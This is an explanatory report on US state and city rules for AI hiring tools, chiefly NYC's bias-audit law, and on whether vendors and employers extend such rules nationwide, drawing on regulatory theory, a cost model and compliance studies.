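# Do State AI Employment Rules Become National Standards?

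## What do state AI hiring rules require, and what would make one a national standard?

Many employers in the United States use software to screen, score or rank job applicants. Since 2020 Illinois, New York City, California and Colorado have adopted rules for this software, on top of the federal discrimination laws that apply to every method of hiring. Some of the rules require employers to tell applicants about the software. New York City's rule requires an outside auditor to test it for bias every year. Each rule covers only people or jobs with some tie to the place that passed it, but vendors sell the software nationwide, so a rule in one city or state might change hiring elsewhere.

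Scholars of regulation call this kind of reach the California effect. The EA Forum's entry *California effect* defines it as a shift of regulation toward jurisdictions with stricter standards, and cites David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up*. The classic case is California's car emissions limits, which other states and carmakers adopted. Whether hiring rules spread the same way depends a good deal on how the software works and who controls it.

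### The software and the companies behind it

For example, an applicant uploads a résumé to a company's careers page. A program called a parser extracts the past jobs, degrees and skills into database fields. A matching model scores those fields against the job description, and a ranking algorithm sorts the applicants. The employer sets a cutoff, and a recruiter may never open the files below it. Some employers add another stage, such as a game that software scores for personality traits, or a video interview that applicants record alone and a program analyzes.

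Sharma and Molamohammadi count more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The tools range from programs that draft job descriptions to ones that predict which hires will stay. Around 2020, when Illinois became the first state to regulate AI analysis of video interviews, vendors such as HireVue sold tools that analyzed applicants' facial expressions, body language, word choice and tone of voice, according to the law firm Frost Brown Todd.

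Regulators worry mainly about discrimination. The California Civil Rights Council gives the example of a tool that rejects women because it copies the pattern of a company's mostly male workforce (*Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). Sharma and Molamohammadi report that in video tools, a headscarf or a background object can shift an applicant's personality score.

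Some of the statutes call the vendor that builds and sells a tool the "developer" and the employer that uses it the "deployer". A finished system often combines work from several firms. One firm's parser may feed another firm's ranking model, while a platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed holds the applicant data. The employer picks the vendor, chooses the settings and is legally responsible for discrimination, but it usually can't inspect the algorithm and often receives only a high-level summary of it. The vendor knows the algorithm but sees little of how it performs for each customer. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a parser that is harmless by itself can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cutoff.

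A vendor can write the code once and give customers access over the internet, so an insurer in Ohio and a bank in Manhattan can run the same ranking model. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows one audit to pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. But customers choose their own settings and vendors customize their products, so the same tool can behave differently from one customer to the next. A vendor facing a strict state requirement can therefore build it into the product for everyone or switch it on only for the customers who need it.

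### The rules and their dates

| Rule | Start date | Whom it binds | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | January 1, 2020 | Employers that use AI to analyze recorded interviews for positions based in Illinois | Notify applicants, explain how the AI works and get consent, all before the interview |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | January 1, 2023; enforcement from July 5, 2023 | Employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) in the city | Have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city |
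| California, civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Employers and other entities under the state's employment discrimination law | Avoid discriminatory use of automated systems; keep the data for four years |
| Illinois, amendment to the Human Rights Act | January 1, 2026 | Employers, generally those with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year | Avoid AI use with a discriminatory effect; give notice of AI use |
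| California, privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) | January 1, 2027, for the ADMT duties | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act that use ADMT for significant decisions | Give notice before use, an opt-out (with exceptions) and access to information |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Developers and deployers of ADMT that materially influences important decisions | Developers document the tool for deployers; deployers give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review |

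Both Illinois dates come from state statutes, the Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 42/5* for video interviews and its *Public Act 103-0804* for the wider ban on discriminatory AI. The details of the notice required under the 2026 amendment remain unsettled. The state's Department of Human Rights withdrew its draft notice rules on June 2, 2026, less than three weeks after publishing them, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026).

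California's two entries come from different agencies. The Civil Rights Council's regulations apply existing discrimination law to automated systems. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but the agency gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to meet the duties on automated decision-making technology, or ADMT (*California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). Businesses already using ADMT must comply by that date, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The duties apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, according to the employment law firm Littler. Colorado also uses the term ADMT, but the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines it to include rankings and scores that only guide or assist a decision. An employer whose recruiters weigh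 every score themselves could therefore be covered by Colorado's rules but not by California's ADMT duties.

When Colorado's governor signed the state's new law in May 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay its start date. The new law replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024 a few weeks before that act was due to start on June 30, 2026, so the older act will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained. The table omits California's newest workplace law, SB 947, because it deals with discipline and firing. That law starts on July 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' digest of *SB 947* (2026).

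Colorado is unusual in placing a general documentation duty on vendors. Under New York City's guidance, the vendor is not responsible for the audit, and both Illinois laws address employers. California's privacy rules place lighter demands on vendors. *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, from the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, advises businesses that supply automated decision-making technology to others to compile the information their customers may need for risk assessments. Most of these rules therefore affect vendors only through their customers. A vendor that redesigns its product because of Local Law 144 is doing more than the law requires.

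### How a rule can travel

A rule spreads de facto when firms follow it in places where it is not law. For example, a hospital chain with no jobs in New York City would be following the city's rule de facto if it commissioned a bias audit on the city's model. A rule spreads de jure when other governments enact a similar one, which firms must then follow. This happened in Connecticut with SB 5, whose hiring provisions start on October 1, 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes those provisions as deriving from laws such as New York City's. Connecticut kept the AEDT category and the idea of notice but left out the compulsory bias audit.

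The other two terms describe what a single firm does. Uniform compliance means applying one jurisdiction's rule to all of a firm's customers or applicants. A vendor would do this if it paid for a New York-style audit each year and gave the results to every customer, including those in Texas. Segmentation means complying only where the rule applies, or withdrawing the product there. An employer segments when it shows New York City's AEDT notice only to applicants with an address in the city, which is all the law requires. A firm's choice depends on its costs, its legal risk and how easily it can tell its customers or applicants apart.

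The same firm may well follow some state rules nationwide and others only in the states that impose them. The Washington Legal Foundation paper advises employers to test their tools for discriminatory effects even where no law demands an audit, but to prepare separate notices for Illinois and Connecticut. Employers may ignore this advice, but it suggests that testing could spread while notices stay local. A single yes or no for each law would hide that difference.

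### Where the influence would show

The deepest change would be to the product. A video-interview vendor might stop scoring facial expressions for all customers, or a ranking tool might add a screen where a recruiter has to review each rejection. Design changes are good evidence of a national standard, because a vendor that removes a feature everywhere gives up something it could still sell in most states. But a firm can comply with some of these rules without changing the product. New York City requires no particular action after a bad audit result, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, although other discrimination laws still apply.

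The influence of Local Law 144 should be clearest in testing and documentation. The audit compares groups by their impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 120 men and 36 of 90 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's ratio is 0.8. Colorado's law instead requires the vendor to describe the tool's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations, and to tell deployers about material changes. A vendor that had written such a document for Colorado could give it to customers elsewhere with almost no extra work.

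Contracts between vendors and employers are harder to observe. An employer that owes an audit but can't inspect the tool needs the vendor's help, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can refuse it under Local Law 144 by citing trade secrets. The employer can bargain for cooperation before it buys. Colorado's law voids clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving ADMT, a change that Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, said called for immediate review of vendor contracts. If vendors responded by changing their standard terms nationwide, the rule would have spread without applicants noticing. Outsiders rarely see these contracts, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence of whether this has happened.

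The last place to look is the treatment of applicants, meaning whether they receive notice, an explanation, a chance to refuse or a review by a person. This is the easiest part to observe, since anyone can read a careers page. Employers can also easily vary it by state, because they usually know where the job is and where the applicant lives.

### The test

A rule is a de facto national standard only if firms do what it requires in places where it does not apply to them, and would not do so if the rule did not exist.

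To judge whether firms follow a rule where it does not bind them, we need to know where it does, and that varies by law. New York City's audit duty depends mainly on the job. It covers jobs at an office in the city, even part time, and fully remote jobs attached to such an office. The notice duty depends on where the candidate lives. If someone in Chicago applies for a Manhattan job, the hiring tool therefore needs an audit, but the city's law does not require the employer to notify that person. Illinois's video law depends on where the job is, and California's privacy rules protect California residents.

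An audit summary on a national bank's website therefore doesn't show that New York City's rule has spread, since the bank has jobs to fill in Manhattan and anyone can read its website. Nationwide data in an audit is weak evidence too, because the city permits it and asks for an explanation when an auditor limits the data to one region. Better evidence would be an audit summary from an employer with no ties to the city, or a vendor's promise of yearly audits in its contracts with such employers.

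It is harder to show why employers test for bias than to show that they do. They had reasons to test long before 2023. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that its procedure is related to the job. California's 2025 rules added another reason, because a bias audit can help an employer that faces a discrimination claim, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) pointed out. A vendor that calculates impact ratios may have started because of the federal guidelines, a lawsuit or a customer's concerns.

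Timing helps to separate these causes. A change that a firm made before lawmakers took up a rule cannot be evidence of that rule's influence. A change made between enactment and the start date can be, because firms prepare for new rules. Colorado's 2024 act could have influenced firms only through such preparation. The details of a change help more than its timing. Local Law 144 requires the published summary to give the date on which the employer began using the tool, the number of people in an unknown category, and impact ratios for combinations of sex and race. An employer outside the city that published exactly those items would almost certainly have taken them from the city's law, whereas a general promise of "fairness testing" could have many sources. A firm's statement that it changed a product for everyone because of a particular law would also be strong evidence, if its conduct matched.

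Evidence against a rule being a national standard would include state-by-state settings, notices that appear only for some addresses, a feature withdrawn in one state, or a product change that something other than the law explains better. Widespread noncompliance inside the jurisdiction would also count against it, since firms that ignore a rule where it applies are unlikely to follow it voluntarily elsewhere.

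As more of these laws take effect, it will become harder to tell which one led an employer to change its practices. An employer that gives notice to every applicant in the country in 2027 may be responding to Illinois, New York City, California and Colorado together. In that case, the laws together would have changed its conduct nationally, but no single law would have set the standard.

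## When do companies apply one place's rule everywhere?

The idea of a California effect came out of a debate about trade. Critics of globalization feared that countries would weaken their labor and environmental rules to attract business, much as US states had loosened their corporate law to compete with Delaware. In *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade often strengthens regulation instead. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains that companies exporting to a large, rich market have to meet its strict standards. Once they have paid to adapt, they want their own government to adopt the same standards, because they can then make more uniform products at a larger scale and their rivals at home have to catch up. Environmental groups want the same law for their own reasons, so the two often become allies.

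In Vogel's account, a rule spreads because a second government adopts it. Many later writers give a simpler explanation, that carmakers built every car to California's standard because making two versions cost more. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), points out that Vogel did not suggest this. If Vogel's account holds for hiring software, a state hiring law would become national mainly because other legislatures adopted it. We should then look for vendors lobbying other states to copy the law, rather than vendors following it where they don't have to.

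### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union shapes global markets through market forces, without needing treaties, matching laws elsewhere, or other countries' cooperation. Few multinational companies can afford to leave the EU, and many of them find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to follow several sets.

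*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) names five conditions for companies to apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules, and a willingness to make them strict. The rules must bind "inelastic" targets, which can't easily move away. The company's production or conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that keeping different standards for different markets is illegal, technically impractical or uneconomic.

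No US state or city comes close to the EU in market size. About one American in nine lives in California, one in forty in New York City and fewer than one in fifty in Colorado. But population understates New York City's reach. If a vendor sells to national banks and retailers, many of its customers may have some jobs in the city, even if only a few of their applicants are there. The vendor would risk losing national accounts if it refused to support the audit the city requires.

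States differ in their capacity to regulate. California has a privacy agency, while Illinois has not finalized its notice rules. When a state enforces its rules weakly, companies also have few compliance practices to extend to other states.

State rules can be hard to rank by strictness. Frankenreiter calls two standards "nested" when complying with one automatically satisfies the other. California's and Washington's car limits can be nested, since a car clean enough for the stricter limit also meets the looser one. Most hiring rules are not nested. For example, a New York bias audit does not satisfy Illinois's consent requirement for video interviews. An employer that wanted one practice for the whole country would have to combine the requirements of several laws, and there may be no single strictest rule to adopt.

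The fourth condition looks weak for hiring. Consumers won't move abroad to escape a product rule, but a company hiring a remote analyst can attach the job to an office in New Jersey. Some jobs can't be moved, such as a hospital's nursing jobs in Manhattan. A company can also keep the job where it is and stop using the software, since recruiters can still read résumés. In California, it can even keep the software and avoid the ADMT duties if it has meaningful human involvement.

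Most of the argument depends on the fifth condition, non-divisibility. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) describes three kinds. Her example of legal non-divisibility is a global merger, which companies can't complete in some countries and not in others, so the strictest competition authority prevails. Her example of technical non-divisibility is data privacy, because companies increasingly design products to one privacy standard from the start. Economic non-divisibility comes from economies of scale. She adds that some companies could divide their products but choose not to, because they don't want some customers to learn that they get less protection than others.

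State hiring laws have no equivalent of the merger, because an employer can lawfully complete a hire in Texas whatever New York City requires. They can still create legal pressure elsewhere indirectly. Suppose an audit in New York City shows that a ranking model selects women at 60% of the rate for men. The vendor then has evidence of a possible fault in a model it also sells in Texas, where federal discrimination law applies. It might fix the model for everyone, or separate the two products so that a fault in one is no longer evidence of a fault in the other.

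### One version or two?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied this theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. It split a company's decision into two steps. The company first decides whether to stay in the regulated market. If it stays, it compares the profit from selling the compliant product everywhere with the profit from also selling a non-compliant version outside that market. The compliant product may earn less abroad if customers dislike it, and supplying it to more customers may add compliance costs. Offering a second version brings duplication costs, because the company has to maintain two products and work out which customers should get which.

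The cost of offering two versions of a product depends on how early they diverge. A rule about training data can split a product near the beginning, since the company may have to collect new data and train another model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". A duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot splits the product at the end, when the company only has to add a line of text. Tesla also made a late split. After Europe's driver-assistance rules were revised in 2018, it cut back its Autopilot features there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

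Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that the EU's rules for hiring and worker-management tools would spread, but they were unsure. Bad publicity, such as the news that Amazon's résumé-screening tool favored men, might push companies to follow strict standards voluntarily. But compliance might make a tool work less well. The traits that predict a good employee may also differ between regions, so a vendor might train separate versions anyway and would then lose little by keeping them separate. They expected rules to spread more readily to tools on large international platforms such as LinkedIn, where separate versions cost more.

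They also expected more uniformity in markets with a few dominant companies, because those companies can all adopt the strict standard without a rival undercutting them. Human resources software doesn't look like such a market because so many tools are on sale, although a few platforms are very large.

Their forecast has not yet been properly tested. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) judged it too early to tell whether the AI Act was setting a global standard, but found the first signs less encouraging than EU policymakers might have hoped.

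### A simple cost model

A short formula describes a vendor's choice between offering one version and two. Suppose the vendor has n customers, and a share s of them are in the regulated place. Compliance costs k dollars per customer per year. Keeping a separate version for everyone else costs F dollars per year, however many customers use it.

Uniform compliance then costs k·n. Segmentation costs k·n·s for the regulated customers, plus F. The vendor pays for the regulated customers either way, so uniform compliance is cheaper when

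k·n·(1 − s) < F

The left side is the cost of extending compliance to customers whom the law doesn't cover.

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, 80 of them in the regulated place, and a separate version for that place would cost $300,000 a year. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If compliance costs $100 per customer, extending it to the other 920 customers costs $92,000, so the vendor complies everywhere. If compliance costs $2,000 per customer, extending it would cost $1,840,000, so the vendor keeps a separate version. The two options cost the same when compliance costs about $326 per customer.

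The vendor can also withdraw the product from the regulated place. At $2,000 per customer, segmentation costs $460,000 a year, with $160,000 for the 80 regulated customers and $300,000 for the separate version. If those 80 customers bring in less than $460,000 in profit before compliance costs, or $5,750 each, the vendor does better to withdraw.

A jurisdiction's market size strongly affects whether a vendor stays, but for small jurisdictions it hardly affects whether the vendor offers one version or two. With compliance at $100 per customer, raising the regulated share from 2% to 12% lowers the left side of the formula, the cost of extending compliance to everyone, only from $98,000 to $88,000. The vendor's size matters much more. A vendor with 10,000 customers would pay $920,000 to extend the same compliance to everyone, so it would offer two versions where the smaller vendor would not.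 If costs drive the decision, large companies should be the ones that treat places differently.

So far the model leaves out what customers think of compliance. If customers outside the regulated place would pay an extra b dollars a year for a compliant product, k − b replaces k. When b is larger than k, uniform compliance is more profitable even if a separate version costs nothing. This could matter for hiring tools. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers may be unable to judge whether an AI product discriminates even after using it, so they might value evidence of compliance. Crum similarly argues that AI companies can't create enough trust by themselves, and that regulation can help them sell.

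### Why an audit spreads more easily than an appeal

Some duties in state hiring laws cost much more per customer than others. Once a company has written an audit report or a description of a tool, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing, so the company saves little by withholding it. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect documentation to spread, since some customers will appreciate it and few will object.

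An audit is a little harder to reuse across customers than a description, because vendors must renew it every year and customers with different settings may need separate tests. A vendor with a poor result also has a reason not to send it to customers who haven't asked for it.

Duties owed to each applicant work differently, because their cost grows with the number of applicants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employer gets 5,000 applications a year, 1% of applicants request human review of a rejection, and each review takes $40 of staff time. The employer pays $2,000 a year, and the cost doubles if applications double. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise say that human oversight may require more staff if a company extends it worldwide. They compare it to content moderation at Facebook, which employed between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators according to one 2021 report. An opt-out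 has a similar cost, because the employer has to run a second process for everyone who chooses it.

A notice costs very little per applicant, and so does limiting it to the applicants who are owed one. Employers therefore choose between the two for other reasons. One might show everyone the same notice because that is simpler, while another might limit it because a notice could put applicants off or invite complaints.

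Maintaining a separate version of a product for one place is most expensive when a law forces a change to the underlying model. If New York City banned a common type of training data, few vendors would want to build and maintain a second model for the rest of the country. But none of the main state and city rules requires a specific redesign of that kind, so the strongest reason for uniform compliance rarely applies.

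The vendor and the employer also decide separately whether to apply a rule everywhere. The vendor usually gains from reusing a document, while the employer bears most of the cost of notices and appeals. We should therefore expect audits and documentation to spread to other places more than applicants' rights do, even when they come from the same law.

### Cars

Federal law gives California's car standards much of their reach. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. It makes an exception for California, which regulated car emissions before the federal government did. California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which the agency must grant unless it finds one of three defects. One is that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".

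Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. More than a dozen have done so. Because these states can't write a third standard of their own, carmakers face at most two sets of rules, and each state that joins California makes the second set harder to ignore.

The history fits Vogel's account better than the simpler story. For years carmakers segmented the market by selling some models in separate "California" and "49-state" versions. In the late 1990s, after northeastern states had moved to adopt California's rules, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationwide under a voluntary federal program. Several of those states accepted the program in place of California's rules. The carmakers went beyond what the law required in much of the country, but they did so under pressure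 from states that were copying California.

The arrangement also depends on the federal government. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions that canceled EPA waivers for California. One waiver covered the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered heavy trucks. Congress passed the resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent agency rules by simple majority. California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver isn't a rule under that act, a view the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had also taken. Unless the courts side with the states, California can't enforce the three sets of standards, and neither can the states that copied them. The resolutions didn't change the provision that allows waivers.

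Hiring laws have neither part of this arrangement. States don't need a federal waiver to regulate hiring software, so the federal government has no waiver to cancel, although Congress could still preempt their laws. But a state that follows New York City or Colorado doesn't have to copy the text exactly. Connecticut, for example, left out the audit. A vendor could therefore face many slightly different rules, and a product that meets one might not meet another.

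### Privacy

Privacy is a better test of whether companies extend a rule to places where the law doesn't require it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to have a company delete it. The GDPR doesn't generally cover dealings between American companies and American customers, and U.S. federal law imposes much lighter duties. But Google and Facebook announced privacy changes for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect.

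Frankenreiter checked whether other companies had done the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, including 357 sites run from the US or elsewhere outside the EU and aimed at American users. Many of these sites rewrote their policies around the time the GDPR took effect. Because a rewritten policy can still reserve the new rights for Europeans, he also had coders check the policies of 150 of these sites by hand against nine GDPR requirements.

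By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for EU users, but only 10 did so for American users. The average site met about three requirements for EU users and 1.2 for American users. Airbnb's policy shows how easily a company can treat users differently by location. In April 2018 it told all users that they could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

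The sites that did treat everyone alike also don't fit the cost theory well. Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their protections for at least some users, Frankenreiter found that those with more visitors were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. Under the cost model, large sites should be the ones that treat the two groups differently, because they can spread the cost of a separate system over more users. Sites with a larger share of European visitors were also more likely to give both groups the same rights, which does fit the theory. Frankenreiter suggests that some companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for protecting privacy. In the model's terms, they may have acted because b was large rather than because F was.

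Other evidence is more favorable to the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to erase their data and to take it to another service. The thesis counted two rights, while Frankenreiter asked whether sites met most of nine requirements. Both results could be right, because some rights may have spread widely while the full set was offered only in Europe. Neither study measured how companies handled the data. A company could have rebuilt its systems for everyone and still promised the new rights only to Europeans.

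There is less evidence on California's own privacy law, which took effect in January 2020. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to customers across the United States. This is a clear example of uniform compliance, but it comes from one large company with a reputation to protect. Many journalists expected the law to have nationwide effects because they assumed companies would find it too expensive to treat Californians separately. Frankenreiter's results cast doubt on that assumption, although he did not measure responses to the California law.

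The privacy evidence is most relevant to notices, opt-outs and appeals, which companies grant person by person, as they do privacy rights. It is less relevant to audits or changes to a shared model. Frankenreiter cautions that companies may find it easier to separate users by country than by state. That would make uniform compliance more likely within the US than his results imply. But employers can probably separate people by state more easily than websites can, because they usually have the applicant's address, while a website often has to guess where a visitor lives.

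## Did New York City's bias audit law change hiring tools outside the city?

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of these predictions because it makes employers publish documents that outsiders can count. When the City Council passed the bill in November 2021, supporters compared it to an earlier city rule that had become a national standard (Fortune, 2021). Local Law 144 has not become one. Some vendors have commissioned audits that the law doesn't require of them, and customers outside the city can read those audits. But researchers have not shown that employers elsewhere took on the law's duties, and they have not been able to tell whether anyone redesigned a tool because of it. One employer said it had stopped using hiring tools covered by the law for its city jobs but still used them elsewhere.

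### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to help an employer make an employment decision. Screening counts as a decision, so a tool that only weeds out applicants in the first round may need an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says a tool that searches a résumé bank for people to invite doesn't need one, because those people haven't applied for a job yet. The computer must also help decide how much each input counts. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of the auditors, points out that if a manager sets all the weights by hand, the tool falls outside the law even when the weights are discriminatory.

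The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, such as a recruiter's judgment (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

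Suppose a bank and a retailer license the same ranking model. The bank chooses fifty applicants to interview based only on their scores, so it needs an audit. The retailer doesn't need one because it gives equal weight to the score, past experience and a phone interview, and never lets the score overrule the other two. The same software scores someone who applies to both companies, but the law protects that person only at the bank. If the retailer's managers in practice pay most attention to the score, it isn't clear how anyone would find out, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes.

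An employer can therefore leave the law's scope without moving jobs or changing its software, simply by giving the score less weight or saying that it does. This makes the law a poor fit for Bradford's theory, which applies only when a rule's targets can't easily escape it.

DCWP issued two drafts and held two public hearings before adopting the rules in April 2023 (DCWP 2023). Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments from the last round. Civil society groups often asked the agency to drop the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked to keep it, and it stayed. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. These vendors were still trying to narrow New York's rule, whereas in Vogel's account, companies that have adapted to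 a strict rule want other governments to adopt it. Audit firms supported independent audits in their comments, and they would gain new business if other places copied the law.

### The audit, the notice and the fines

DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors for the yearly bias audit, but it excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a significant financial interest in either company. The auditor normally works from records of real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data", for which DCWP has set no standards. The auditor may not guess applicants' race or sex, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

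The main calculation is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. That is below the 0.8 threshold in the 1978 federal guidelines, known as the four-fifths rule. Selecting eight more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone can't prove or rule out illegal discrimination.

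Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in this example could publish its 0.75 and keep using the tool unless another law forbade it.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. An employer that interviews only people who score above 90 may learn little from this. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while very few women score above 90, and the audit's ratio would still be close to 1.

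The employer must post or link to a summary of the audit results on the employment section of its website. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool and name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. For job applicants, a general notice on the careers page is enough. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in practice employers have to offer an alternative to the tool only where another law requires it, for example for a disability. Fortune had described the 2021 bill as giving candidates the option of another process, such as review by a person.

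Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues found the law unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The total could be far higher if each applicant counted as a separate violation.

Groves and colleagues explain that the city left vendors out of these duties mainly because few of them are likely to be headquartered in New York. DCWP's guidance still expressly allows vendors to pay for an independent audit of their own tools.

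### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues made a systematic count a few months after enforcement began. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. The students searched as job seekers would, for no more than 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

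| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by mail or email. The sample also leaned toward professional jobs because most of the employers on the original list had recently hired Cornell graduates.

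Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers needed an audit, so the first row can't be read as a compliance rate of about 5%. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use an AEDT, or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students didn't look. It may also be breaking the law, knowingly or not. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one.

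Null compliance also makes the law's reach harder to measure, because researchers who can't tell which employers the law binds can't easily tell which ones are following it voluntarily. The four audits from employers with no open city jobs may not have been voluntary compliance. The students recorded only whether an employer had a vacancy in the city on the day they looked, and an employer with no vacancy in early November may have been hiring in Manhattan in September. The researchers had also removed businesses in states well beyond New York before they drew the sample, so the study could not have included a company in Oregon that had copied the city's audit.

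Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched more broadly. They looked for every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024, using search engines and auditors' websites as well as employers' careers pages. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had posted an audit.

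An Ohio employer with no jobs in the city could have turned up in this search if it had voluntarily published an audit that mentioned Local Law 144. The published results don't separate organizations with city jobs from those without, so they can't show whether any employers did this. As a rough upper limit, even if all 31 organizations had published voluntarily, which is very unlikely, they would be a tiny share of American employers. The search certainly missed some audits, and employers can commission an audit without publishing it. But publishing audits, one of the law's main requirements, had not become common practice anywhere by late 2024.

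### An employer that kept its tools out of the city

The clearest evidence of how a single employer treated different places comes from the follow-up survey in *Null Compliance*. Of the 26 employers that completed it, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used AEDTs more widely but had chosen not to use them for jobs based in New York City, to comply with the law.

This is segmentation, and it meets a demanding standard of proof because the company's conduct differed by location and the company itself named the law as the reason. But the evidence comes from only one company, and the researchers had to rely on its word. They don't name it or say which tools it withdrew. Still, nobody has yet documented the opposite case, in which an employer with no ties to New York adopted the audit because of the city's law.

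Under the cost model in the previous section, a company might withdraw its tool from the city if it has few jobs there. Recruiters could read those résumés at little cost. Publishing an audit also carries a risk that the model left out. Suppose the company uses one ranking tool for 50,000 applicants a year, 2,000 of them for city jobs. If it publishes an audit with a ratio of 0.75, a rejected applicant in Texas can read the result and might use it in a federal discrimination case. The company would take on a nationwide legal risk to keep using the tool for 4% of its applicants. It could avoid the audit and the publicity by dropping the tool in the city.

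Wright and colleagues note that federal agencies have not offered employers any protection in exchange for publishing their audits. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that breaking the city's law is safer than giving plaintiffs evidence. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

It is hard to say how common withdrawal is. Some of the 23 employers that said the law didn't apply may never have used such tools. Others may have started giving scores less weight, perhaps only in New York. The survey answers don't show which employers did which, and employers with something to hide were probably less likely to reply.

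### Vendors' audits and shared data

Vendors provide the better evidence of spread. In 2023, Groves and colleagues found 19 public audits that claimed a connection to Local Law 144. Five came from vendors, which the law doesn't bind. Wright and colleagues report the same split in a pilot search a month after enforcement began, so the two counts overlap and shouldn't be added together. Groves and colleagues report that employers did less than the law seemed to require, while some vendors and platforms did more.

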